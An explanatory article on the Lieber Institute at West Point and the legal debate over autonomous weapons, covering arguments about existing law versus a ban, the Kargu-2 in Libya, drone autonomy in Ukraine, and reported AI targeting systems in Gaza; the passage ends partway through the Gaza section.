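# The Lieber Institute at West Point on autonomous weapons

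## The institute and the law it applies

The Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare is a research institute at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which educates future US Army officers. It studies the law of armed conflict (LOAC), the international rules on how armies may fight, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. On its blog, Articles of War, military lawyers and academics argue about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Much of the argument is about whether rules made for human soldiers and commanders already cover these weapons well enough, or whether states should agree on new ones. The institute also edits a book series, Lieber Studies, with Oxford University Press, and is writing a manual on international law and artificial intelligence in war.

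The Lieber Institute starts from the existing rules. In its statement of purpose, it says the law's force depends on whether the rules "remain definitive, understood, and accepted", and it worries that states no longer agree on the contentious ones. It aims to keep the law relevant through research, events and teaching. This programme reflects a wish to maintain the law, but it doesn't show what its writers think about banning any particular weapon.

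### Founding, name and people

The institute began in 2016 under the academy's Center for the Rule of Law, according to *Lieber Institute for Law & Land Warfare*, a May 2022 brochure for donors from the West Point Association of Graduates. The center was founded in 2009, according to West Point magazine's *The Legacy of Research and Innovation at West Point* (2017). The institute officially opened with a workshop at West Point on 24–26 October 2016. The workshop had the same title as the first Lieber Studies volume, *Complex battlespaces*, which two Army lawyers, Winston Williams and Christopher Ford, edited.

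Articles of War's *Lieber Workshop 2024* (2024) counts the October 2024 meeting as the eighth annual workshop, but it would be the ninth if one had been held every year since 2016. One year was probably skipped, and the obvious guess is 2020, because of the pandemic.

The institute was originally called the Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare. It had dropped "Land" by November 2023, when *Legal Experts Share Insights at West Point to Elevate Military Law Dynamics* (Garcia, 2023) used the present name. The most likely reason is that its work had expanded beyond land warfare. At the 2024 workshop, participants discussed undersea cables, flights over archipelagos, commercial satellites and cyber operations. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Strengthening cooperation on dissemination of IHL*, an account of a visit in June 2025, still uses the old name.

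The institute is part of West Point's Department of Law and Philosophy, according to the academy's *Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare*. San Juan (2024), in *West Point Transforms to Address Future Warfare Challenges*, presented the department's recent creation as a response to technologies that were pushing the laws of war to their limits.

The Lieber Institute's *BG Shane Reeves* profile credits Reeves, an Army lawyer who later became the academy's dean, with founding the institute. Williams, who heads the law department, is now co-director, according to the University of Reading's *Colonel Winston Williams* page. The other co-director is Sean Watts, a law professor and former tank officer and military lawyer who helped draft the Tallinn Manual, an experts' restatement of the law on cyber warfare. The Lieber Institute's *Prof Sean Watts* profile also lists him as co-editor-in-chief of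 the blog and co-general editor of the books, so he helps edit most of what the institute publishes. Robert Lawless is research director and manages the book series, according to West Point's *Rob Lawless* page.

Beyond its small staff, the institute has a larger group of affiliates with posts elsewhere. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project and teaches at the University of Reading in England, is a distinguished scholar of the institute. Chris Jenks, a senior fellow, teaches law in Texas, advises the Army's legal corps on the law of war and has presented on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, according to a Texas Tech University speaker biography.

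Each autumn the institute holds an invitation-only workshop on a subject chosen by that year's Lieber Scholar. Authors submit draft chapters in advance, panels discuss them, and the revised chapters become a Lieber Studies volume. The 2023 scholar, Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, chose the protection of civilians. On its *Events* page, the institute announced a November 2025 workshop under Ashley Deeks, a law professor, on AI in multinational operations, covering topics from targeting to autonomous weapons.

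Private money pays for part of the Lieber Institute's work. The graduates' association asked donors for $700,000 to fund seven years of workshops and $1 million to endow the publications. The institute's *Partnerships* list includes Army Futures Command, which works on the Army's next generation of weapons, and the Red Cross, which has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Harvard, Columbia and NATO's cyber defence centre are also partners. The institute's *Education* page describes a yearly exercise with Emory University in which cadets work through a conflict scenario and give a legal briefing to a notional commander.

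The institute is named after Francis Lieber, a Berliner who fought Napoleon's army as a teenager, reached the United States in 1827 and became a professor at what is now Columbia University. During the American Civil War, the Union's general-in-chief, Henry Halleck, asked Lieber about the status of Confederate fighters who dressed as civilians. Lieber answered, then proposed written rules for the whole army, as two Army lawyers, Charles Pede and Joshua Berry, recount in Articles of War's *Francis Lieber’s Living Legacy* (2020). President Lincoln approved the rules in 1863 as General Orders No. 100, the "Lieber Code". The code covered the protection of civilians, the humane treatment of prisoners regardless of race, and the permissible methods of war. Other countries copied it, and it became a model for the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, treaty rules on land warfare that remain in force.

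### Whose opinion a post expresses

The blog opened on 5 August 2020 with Reeves and Watts as editors. They took its title from the regulations that the Continental Congress issued to the army in 1775, and in their welcome post on Articles of War (2020) they promised a range of views "united by a sound understanding and portrayal of the law". One of the launch articles, by Deeks, discussed how autonomy affects legal decision-making in the US military. The blog has since run series on responsible AI and on the legal review of autonomous weapons. It has readers in military headquarters as well as universities, and the legal office at NATO's European command acknowledged the help it got from the posts on the war in Ukraine.

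Most of this material gives the views of individual writers, not of the institute. The institute's own projects are the workshops, the Lieber Studies series and the planned AI manual, and its role in the first two is mainly to convene the workshops and edit the series. Lieber Studies volumes, such as the 2019 one on emerging technologies, collect chapters by invited authors. Even the published summary of the 2024 workshop carried a note that its views were those of its two writers and not necessarily those of other participants.

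Affiliated scholars express their own views, both on the blog and in law reviews and other outlets unconnected to West Point. The positions Schmitt defends on autonomous weapons are his own, even when colleagues at the institute share them.

The Articles of War author page *Prof Mike Newton* labels Newton a guest and adds that "authorship does not indicate affiliation" with the blog, the institute or the academy. Under a site-wide disclaimer, all content is unofficial opinion and does not reflect the position of the academy, the Army, the Department of Defense or the US government. This includes posts by serving officers, who write there in their unofficial capacity.

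The blog's *Submissions* page also states that Articles of War does not screen articles to fit an editorial agenda and does not endorse what it publishes. But the same page reserves the right to reject a piece that falls outside "the publication's editorial line". Editors, and sometimes outside experts, review every draft and ask for work that is "legally correct". This is ordinary quality control when the law is settled, but when it is disputed, the people who decide what counts as correct are largely military lawyers and West Point faculty.

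In their launch-day essay on Articles of War, Pede and Berry welcomed outside scholarship but warned that the volume of commentary could leave people unable to tell what the law is from what some want it to be. They stressed state practice, and the advice of military lawyers behind it, as a source of law. Berry is now co-editor-in-chief with Watts, according to Articles of War's *Editorial Board*. The essay suggests why a writer who argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons would find the site congenial, though it doesn't show that the editors turn away calls for a ban.

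A post is good evidence of what its author thinks and weaker evidence of what the editors found sound enough to publish. It does not justify a phrase like "the Lieber Institute argues."

### The rules on attacks and weapons

Most of the modern treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American forces. The US government still accepts the core of the attack rules described below as customary law, though it disputes some of the protocol's wording. Customary law develops from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty.

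Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities and military objectives. A machine-gunner may fire on an enemy patrol but not on the farmers in the next field. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lawless considered a missile-defence system that uses AI to detect and respond to hypersonic missiles, which fly too fast for a slow human response. To satisfy distinction, the AI would have to reliably tell an incoming missile from an airliner.

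Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who could kill a lone sniper only by bringing down a full apartment building would normally have to hold fire. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time, not by how many people died. The rule has no formula for comparing civilian lives with military gain, and the two have no common unit. Doubts about whether software could ever apply the rule start with this problem.

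Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For example, a drone crew unsure whether a truck carries rockets or vegetables keeps watching if it can, and chooses the smaller missile if it fires. Defenders have duties as well. Captain Margaret Kotlik, who helped run the 2023 workshop, told Garcia that an army must keep its data separate from civilian data, because mixing them makes the civilian data targetable.

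A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before its forces use it. Article 36 of the protocol requires every party to conduct one to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. For a drone that homes in on radar signals, the reviewers would ask whether it can distinguish an air-defence battery's radar from a civilian airport's. The United States conducts these reviews as a matter of policy, and the Pentagon has required them since 1974, three years before the protocol existed.

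Weapons reviews mainly apply weapons law, the rules on whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. A weapon may be unlawful because a treaty bans it, as with blinding lasers, because it causes needless suffering, or because no one can direct it at a military target. Targeting law governs how a weapon is used in a particular attack. For example, a rifle would pass any weapons review, but shooting a prisoner with it is still a crime.

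The difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. A munition that recognises tanks by their shape and heat may work very well against an armoured column in an otherwise empty desert. Over a town full of buses and tractors, the same munition could produce an unlawful attack. Someone who thinks in terms of weapons law would accept the munition if it has any lawful use. Someone worried about the town may answer that commanders will not limit its use to the desert.

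Lawless left open the harder questions in the missile-defence case. He did not settle whether reliable performance in development is enough or people must keep monitoring the AI in the field. Nor did he settle whether the law requires a human in the loop during detection and response, or whether a check after the strike would be enough. He added that commanders have their own reasons to refuse a system that misfires. Those reasons only partly address the legal concern, because a weapon that destroyed every enemy tank but also a few tractors might satisfy a commander and still fail the legal test.

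### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on whether a human makes the final choice, so even a simple machine can qualify. Since around 1980, ships have carried guns that, in automatic mode, track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, using nothing that would now be called AI.

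An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or otherwise informs an attack, while a person makes the formal decision. Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* gives as examples Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has reportedly used to generate potential targets in Gaza, and the American Maven system. A system still counts as decision support when a person approves a long list of machine-made targets at a few seconds each, even though that person may add little to the decision. The rules on attacks apply to both autonomous weapons and decision support. To find the human judgement those rules call for, one looks mostly at the decision to switch on an autonomous weapon at a given place and time or, with decision support, at the approval of each target.

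States discuss the first category under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in these talks, which take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to all the treaty's parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

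## The case for relying on existing law, 2012 to 2022

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had one. It made its case in *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The proposed ban did not cover missiles that chase a target a pilot has chosen, or defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets under human supervision.

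*Losing Humanity* based its legal case mostly on the claim that these machines could not obey LOAC. It argued that a robot could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform and a soldier has to judge what a stranger intends. It also argued that proportionality requires human judgement that no programmer could reproduce. The report cited the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899 that appeals to humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. It added that no one could fairly be held responsible when a fully autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, which would weaken the law as a deterrent. Its main non-legal argument was that robots lack the compassion that sometimes leads soldiers to refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd.

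Michael Schmitt, now a distinguished scholar of the Lieber Institute, wrote two detailed replies to Human Rights Watch in 2013, before the institute existed. At the time, he chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013) appeared in February. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013), written with Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught in the same department, expanded the argument in May.

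### Why autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful

Schmitt mainly objected that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons law with targeting law. Under weapons law, the rule against unnecessary suffering concerns the wound a weapon causes, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program fired the shot. The rule against uncontrollable effects covers germs, and perhaps malware that spreads from military networks to civilian ones, but not a robot with an ordinary gun. The main dispute was over the rule against weapons that no one can aim at a military target.

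Schmitt gave the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful. By the same reasoning, even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could be lawful in itself, if its users could confine it to places without civilians, such as waters far from shipping lanes.

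He attached conditions to this. A weapon meant for city streets would have to distinguish people reliably, or it would be unlawful from the start. A weapon meant for empty areas would need a limit on where it could go. Schmitt and Thurnher added that it arguably needs a time limit too, since few places stay empty of civilians.

This is the strongest part of the reply because it needs no forecast about technology. Wood (2025) reached much the same conclusion twelve years later, that distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but can't support a blanket ban on them. However, the argument shows only that the weapons are not already illegal as a class. States can agree to ban a weapon that existing rules allow, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and Human Rights Watch wanted a new treaty.

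Schmitt's main argument against a new treaty was that it was too early. He wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage and that there was little precedent for banning a weapon before armies fielded it. States did, however, prohibit blinding lasers in 1995, before they came into general use. Human Rights Watch (2014) agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and in a later report urged states to act before the weapons entered arsenals. Schmitt's point about timing is weaker than his point about weapons law, because if nobody knew what the weapons would be able to do, it was also unclear whether commanders could use them lawfully among civilians.

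The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban but still wanted new regulation. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they proposed national rules together with shared interpretations of existing law. Waxman later led the Lieber Institute workshop that led to its 2022 book on the future of the law of armed conflict.

### What the software would have to do

When civilians are nearby, Schmitt's case depends much more on what machines can do. He pointed out that modern sensors could measure an object's shape and speed, identify its type of engine and intercept its communications. This is persuasive for tanks and aircraft but less so for people, because none of this can show whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a civilian.

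He also argued that the law should not hold machines to a higher standard than humans, who make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack. The ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

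These cases show that a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a good decision, but they don't show that a machine would have decided better. A system can detect that an aircraft is climbing without identifying it as an airliner. The Vincennes case supports giving crews clearer information at least as much as it supports taking them out of the decision. Heller (2023) went further, arguing that bias, fear and physical limits distort soldiers' decisions so badly that machines with better sensors and AI will eventually comply with LOAC better than people do. The psychological research he relies on supports his claim about soldiers, but not his forecast about machines.

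The rule on doubt is harder to program. Under LOAC, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Some doubt nearly always remains, so Schmitt set the threshold at the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A machine might measure doubt by assigning values to what its sensors detect. A child-sized figure would lower the likelihood that the target was lawful, and a person launching a missile would raise it. The weapon would hold fire once doubt reached a level that people had set in advance, higher for heavy fighting than for a quiet district. If they set the level unreasonably high, so that the weapon fired despite serious doubt, its attacks would be indiscriminate.

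Schmitt called such software "theoretically achievable" but admitted that it would be very difficult to build. He and Thurnher also noted that a machine has the advantage of having no life to protect, so it could wait until someone fired at it to learn who was hostile. This only helps if the commander is willing to lose the machine.

To judge proportionality, a weapon would have to estimate both civilian harm and military advantage. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating harm, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Software could do something similar. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a command post matters more at the start of a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat.

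Schmitt proposed that people set a cap beforehand on the civilian harm that destroying a given target, such as a tank, could justify. The weapon would not attack if the expected harm exceeded the cap. In February he wrote that operators would have to be able to adjust the cap and that its base level would have to be very conservative. By May he and Thurnher required only one of these. They wrote that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to treat destroying an enemy tank as worth one civilian death. If destroying a tank did not justify any civilian deaths at that point in the war, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed cap.

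A low cap is a sensible safeguard, because most of the mistakes it caused would be failures to shoot. It suits tanks better than targets whose importance varies widely, such as a bridge or a house with one fighter inside. Schmitt and Thurnher offered no method for choosing the number. They replied that the law requires reasonableness, not precision, and that human commanders have no formula either. That is true, but a commander's bad guess affects one decision, while a bad number in the software could affect every attack.

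The case rests on the claim that people would still make the judgements the law requires, only earlier, when programming the weapon and when sending it into a particular area. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore thought it somewhat misleading to describe the human as "out of the loop". They also concluded from this that the longer a weapon operates after its last human input, the less reasonable the decision to launch it generally becomes, because information about where civilians live and travel goes out of date.

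The argument's weak point is its assumption that the commander can understand and adjust the values inside the weapon. *Out of the Loop* mentioned systems that learn, but most of its examples are thresholds that a person enters. As *Rethinking Meaningful Human Control* (2020) argued, machine learning challenges human control, a core part of LOAC. A program that learned to recognise fighters from thousands of images may contain no rule that a commander could read. The commander can still restrict where and when the weapon operates, but has to rely on test results to predict how it will behave, and the tests may not resemble the battlefield.

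Schmitt thought that the key to the controversy was the duty to take precautions, which *Losing Humanity* did not examine. If an available human-controlled weapon would do the same job with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator, the attacker may not use the autonomous one. But the autonomous weapon might be safer for civilians, and then more people would die under a ban. Schmitt conceded that no one could yet say whether this would happen. The point is a fair reason not to rule the weapons out forever, but it gives little reason to expect that they will protect civilians.

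The duty also gives the attacker wide discretion to decide which alternatives are feasible. A weapons review would not limit that discretion. Schmitt explained that reviewers generally do not consider proportionality or precautions, because both depend on the particular attack. He also doubted that reviews would restrict autonomous weapons as a class.

### Who answers for a bad strike

Human Rights Watch feared that no one would be responsible for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. Schmitt replied that someone always programs the weapon and someone decides to use it. A person who programmed it to commit war crimes would be guilty of them. An operator who sent a weapon that could not recognise civilians into a crowded area would also be guilty of a war crime. Commanders would be liable if they ordered the attack, or knew about it and failed to stop it or punish those involved.

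Schmitt's list of responsible people works well for deliberate crimes and obvious misuse. It does not deal with cases where the designers tested the weapon properly and the commander used it reasonably, but it still killed a family because it misread something no one had foreseen. Criminal guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so perhaps no one would be guilty. The same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but if autonomous weapons made many more unpredictable choices, there would be more deaths for which no one was guilty.

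### Whether the law requires human judgement

Some critics object that LOAC requires a human to make the decision to attack, an objection that better technology could not answer. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, rejected this view in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), published in International Law Studies, a Naval War College journal. He is connected to the Lieber Institute through its books, having edited the 2019 Lieber Studies volume *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict* with Ronald Alcala, an Army lawyer who taught at West Point.

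In a companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) found a complete lack of consensus among CCW states that the law requires human control. He thinks the debate about control distracts from a more important question, whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with LOAC. If it can, he argues, the absence of a human decision does not violate the law. As the first article's title suggests, he sees human judgement as a source of error as well as a safeguard.

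The best objection is in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, which argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on the discretion of a reasonable military commander. A person therefore has to make an assessment that others can judge to be reasonable or not, but it is still an open question where in the decision cycle this has to happen.

Jensen's argument is more convincing if the supposed requirement is that a person must approve each target. No treaty rule requires this, and armies have long used weapons that strike without such approval. The objection is stronger against the idea that the law needs no human assessment at all, because a court can't ask a machine, as it can a commander, why an attack seemed reasonable. Schmitt takes a middle position by leaving the assessment to the people who program and launch the weapon. The remaining dispute is whether a judgement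 at launch is enough when the weapon may encounter people and situations the commander did not expect.

In a chapter of the 2019 volume, a collection on how new technologies affect LOAC, law professor Peter Margulies argued that the fight over autonomous weapons had obscured how AI could help people obey the law. Software could make sure planners have the information they need, such as the location of a sewer line under a target. It could also call off a strike when civilians suddenly appear, or warn officers who keep reading new evidence as proof of what they already believe. His claim is more modest than Jensen's because a person still makes the decision. These uses still depend on good data, and on officers who heed warnings and do not treat the absence of one as permission to fire.

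### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Schmitt had written about weapons that were still being designed. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli, with Turkish military support, might have used an autonomous weapon. Their targets were retreating fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors, as an example of a weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

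Journalists asked whether a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time. Hitoshi Nasu, then a law professor at the University of Exeter, discussed the case in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published on Articles of War. He pointed out that the panel had not established that drones operating without supervision had killed anyone, and had not said whether their use was unlawful. He thought the search for a first victim was misguided because the legal questions would be the same either way.

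The legal analysis of the Kargu-2 starts with weapons law. Its maker, STM, designed the drone to attack people, and it finds them by using machine learning to classify images from its camera. An operator can also fly it manually. It explodes close to its target, which limits the area of damage, so its effects are not uncontrollable. The drone would probably pass Schmitt's test if its users could confine it to an area with fighters and no civilians. If STM or a buyer intended it for autonomous attacks in towns, a reviewer would also need proof that it can tell fighters from civilians there.

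Targeting law is harder to satisfy. Software can learn to recognise uniforms, but many fighters in a civil war wear civilian clothes. Detecting weapons only partly solves this, because a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land. Nasu argued that commanders can avoid almost all of the problem by sending the drone only where they expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to confirm this. Proportionality would then hardly matter, since there would be no civilians to harm.

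Even if an area contained only fighters, an attack there could still be unlawful, because LOAC forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or who are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, but some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. A drone might detect that a man has thrown away his rifle, but not that he is unconscious or too badly hurt to let go of it. Nasu warned that using a drone while knowing it cannot spare such people may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which is a crime.

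This exposes a gap in the 2013 argument. Schmitt's examples of places where a weapon need not distinguish lawful targets from protected people involve tanks and warships. A weapon that targets individual people must make that distinction even when no civilians are nearby, because an enemy soldier can become protected in a moment, for example by surrendering. Schmitt and Thurnher noted that the law prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered, but they did not explain how a machine would recognise them.

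Nasu nevertheless concluded that existing law was adequate. He argued that commanders remain accountable for every weapon they use, and that a human decision at the moment of attack is not essential if they have properly limited the conditions of use. He asked why an accurate drone should count as less humane than long-range artillery that kills people in large numbers. That is a good question about an accurate drone, but no one had shown that the drones in Libya were accurate. Under existing law, the right questions were what images STM had trained the software on, where operators had sent the drones, and whether there were wounded men in the area, but outsiders did not have enough evidence to answer them.

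### Early posts on the blog

Other early posts on Articles of War went beyond the case against a ban. In her launch-day post, *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), Ashley Deeks noted that American commanders normally leave many decisions to subordinates in the field. She argued that if programmers have to write legal judgements into software before a war, officials in Washington may want a say in them.

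Deeks's example was software that predicts how dangerous each civilian detainee is. Lawyers would identify the relevant rules in the Fourth Geneva Convention and help choose the facts that matter, such as past hostile acts and links to armed groups. Data scientists would train the system on earlier cases. Military lawyers would then use its predictions to advise the commander on whether a detention was lawful. Because the choices would affect allies and the interpretation of treaties, the State and Justice Departments might want to take part. Deeks saw that this process could give the military more confidence in its tools but could also lead to arguments between agencies, and that the military might dislike having to turn flexible standards into numbers. She took no position on a ban. But her post makes Schmitt's claim that humans would still decide look less reassuring, because those humans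 could be a committee that made its choices years earlier and thousands of miles away.

Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, wrote *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* soon after the CCW meeting of December 2021 ended without a new treaty. Campaigners wanted willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and at least 20 states supported a binding agreement. Cox urged the United States and its allies to resist, because a treaty without the major military powers would not produce real international consensus. He also thought the debate lacked a usable definition of autonomous weapons. A gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells can run under human control, under human supervision or without either, so sorting weapons by human involvement puts the same gun in several categories. He proposed also classifying weapons by purpose and type of programming.

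Cox did not accept that existing law was entirely adequate. He pointed out that an official American commission on AI had misstated the proportionality rule by judging attacks on their results, and had then claimed that autonomous weapons could improve compliance by reducing civilian deaths. But reducing deaths is not the same as improving compliance. Cox argued that if people worry about how many civilians these weapons actually kill, current ideas of accountability will have to change. He goes too far when he suggests that an attack satisfies the basic rules as long as no one deliberately targets civilians or knowingly causes excessive harm. As Schmitt pointed out, sending a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants into a crowd containing both is itself an indiscriminate attack. Cox's main point still holds, and it is a problem for anyone who defends the existing rules by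 promising fewer civilian deaths.

In "Programming Systems Like Soldiers," a 2022 post listed on the Lieber Institute's *Emerging Technologies* page, guest author Camilla Cooper begins by saying it is overdue to move on from whether to ban autonomous weapons to how to make sure armies use them lawfully. In the subtitle, she proposes using the control mechanisms that militaries already have. Schmitt and Thurnher had made a similar comparison when they likened a weapon's programmed limits to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. The comparison is useful because armies have long experience of limiting what their soldiers may do. But armies also rely on soldiers to understand the purpose of an order, so a private told to stop every vehicle at a checkpoint may still let a speeding ambulance through.

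## Ukraine, Gaza and US weapons policy, 2022 to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave writers on Articles of War far more to discuss than the few drones used in Libya. Both armies fly enormous numbers of small attack drones and jam the radio links between the other side's drones and their pilots. In response, both have turned to fibre-optic cables, which are immune to jamming, and to software that completes an attack after the pilot loses contact.

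Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, researchers at think tanks in Washington and London, described this contest in Articles of War's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025). They cited an estimate that AI had raised the strike rate of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The estimate does not measure whether the drones hit the right targets. Ukraine claimed in 2023 that it was already using drones without human oversight, but on both sides a pilot usually chose the target and the software followed it to impact.

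Bendett and Kirichenko thought a complete ban was unlikely, because governments expect autonomy to give them an edge and because drone builders use hobbyist computers that anyone can buy. They suggested that states adopt their own limits, guided by emerging international norms, but worried that doing so would put a state at a disadvantage. For example, if Ukraine trained its drones to spare civilians, Russian soldiers might dress as civilians.

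The law of armed conflict partly addresses that worry. A soldier in civilian clothes remains a lawful target, and one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. But the law can't make software distinguish disguised soldiers from civilians, so a careful army would have to give up some attacks. Voluntary limits are also easiest to drop when a country is losing, and Bendett and Kirichenko wrote that ethics often came second to survival in this war. Governments could act on their proposal without a treaty, but it contains almost no guidance for commanders in the field.

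### Swarms and autonomy by map square

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airbases across Russia with about 100 small drones that it had smuggled close to the targets in wooden containers. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, though the attack looked like the work of a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. In *Whose Decision Was It?* (Articles of War, 2026), Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, used the attack to ask who would be accountable if software took over more of the pilots' work.

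He argued that the answer depends on how a swarm combines its members' readings into one decision, a method its designers choose before it flies. They may require every drone to meet its own threshold before the group attacks. They may plan for the operation to succeed if enough drones get through, in which case no single drone's record shows whether the attack was lawful. Or they may have one drone lead and the rest follow, which makes the decision easy to locate but lets an enemy mislead the whole swarm by deceiving the leader.

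Oktenli wants weapons reviews to cover this choice, so that a reviewer can say beforehand where human judgement comes in, and wants commanders' legal advisers to understand the design too. Oktenli also says armies should keep tamper-proof logs and protect the data the swarm relies on, because logs can look orderly while an enemy slowly feeds the sensors false information. Later in 2026, Articles of War ran two posts under the title "Hollow Control" on a similar danger, that an operator might make the right decision on corrupted information.

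Oktenli is less convincing when he says accountability is easy to trace if every drone must meet its own threshold. His example is Ukraine's small drone teams early in the war, which left a record of human confirmations. But if software checks the thresholds, a log of ten satisfied thresholds contains no human decision. Oktenli also concludes that the law does not need rewriting, although he relies on a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, that lists unsettled law among the causes of the problem. A reviewer who finds the point of human judgement still needs a rule, or at least an agreed interpretation, to decide whether that judgement is enough.

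In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Articles of War, 2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, called the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". Such approval needs a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and Carey argued that the war in Ukraine had undermined all three. He wrote that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often just signing off on the machine's judgement.

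Carey would hold commanders responsible for earlier decisions. Commanders would choose a drone's program, which sets the kinds of target it may attack and how much it may do alone. American warships with the Aegis air-defence system already work this way, since the captain selects a mode for the expected threat and does not approve each interception. Commanders would also divide the battlefield into cells on a map, each with a risk level, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. A drone with the right certification could attack by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops. In a cell with a hospital, a drone with a lower rating would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could obey the limits without a link, and it would switch to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out.

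This plan applies Schmitt's idea that people can make the necessary judgements before the attack. After a bad strike, investigators could ask who classified the cell and when, and whether the drone deserved its rating. The expiry time also deals with Schmitt and Thurnher's concern that a commander's information goes out of date.

Carey's claim that human approval is dead goes too far. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study from the Washington think tank CSIS, described fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage. The technology has since advanced, but Carey accepts that approval can still work with fibre-optic drones and in places without heavy jamming. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that armies can't rely on approval as their main safeguard.

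The cells also raise a legal problem that he does not discuss. As Nasu had pointed out about the Kargu-2, an area without civilians may still contain enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Commanders could reduce the problem by allowing attacks only on vehicles, though the crew of a burning vehicle may also be unable to fight.

Classifying the cells would also take a lot of work. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a kill zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line. A brigade holding ten kilometres of front would therefore have to classify 500 one-kilometre squares across both sides, and reclassify them whenever a window expired. Larger cells would mean less work but would be more likely to include a village. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome AI-drafted maps. But an officer who quickly approved 500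 machine-drafted squares would be giving the kind of signature he objects to.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The debate over Gaza was mostly about software that proposes targets for people to approve. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have reportedly used one system, Gospel, to identify objects to attack and another, Lavender, to identify people. Much of the public information about Lavender comes from anonymous sources in an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call.

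Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, summarised the reporting on Israel's targeting systems in *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a late 2025 post in Articles of War. One system, Lavender, reportedly scored each Palestinian from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war, with an error rate of ten per cent. For supposed junior militants, the only check before a strike was sometimes that the target was male. One source reported spending 20 seconds on each target. Another system, Where's Daddy, reportedly showed when a listed man had gone home to his family, so that the IDF could bomb him there.

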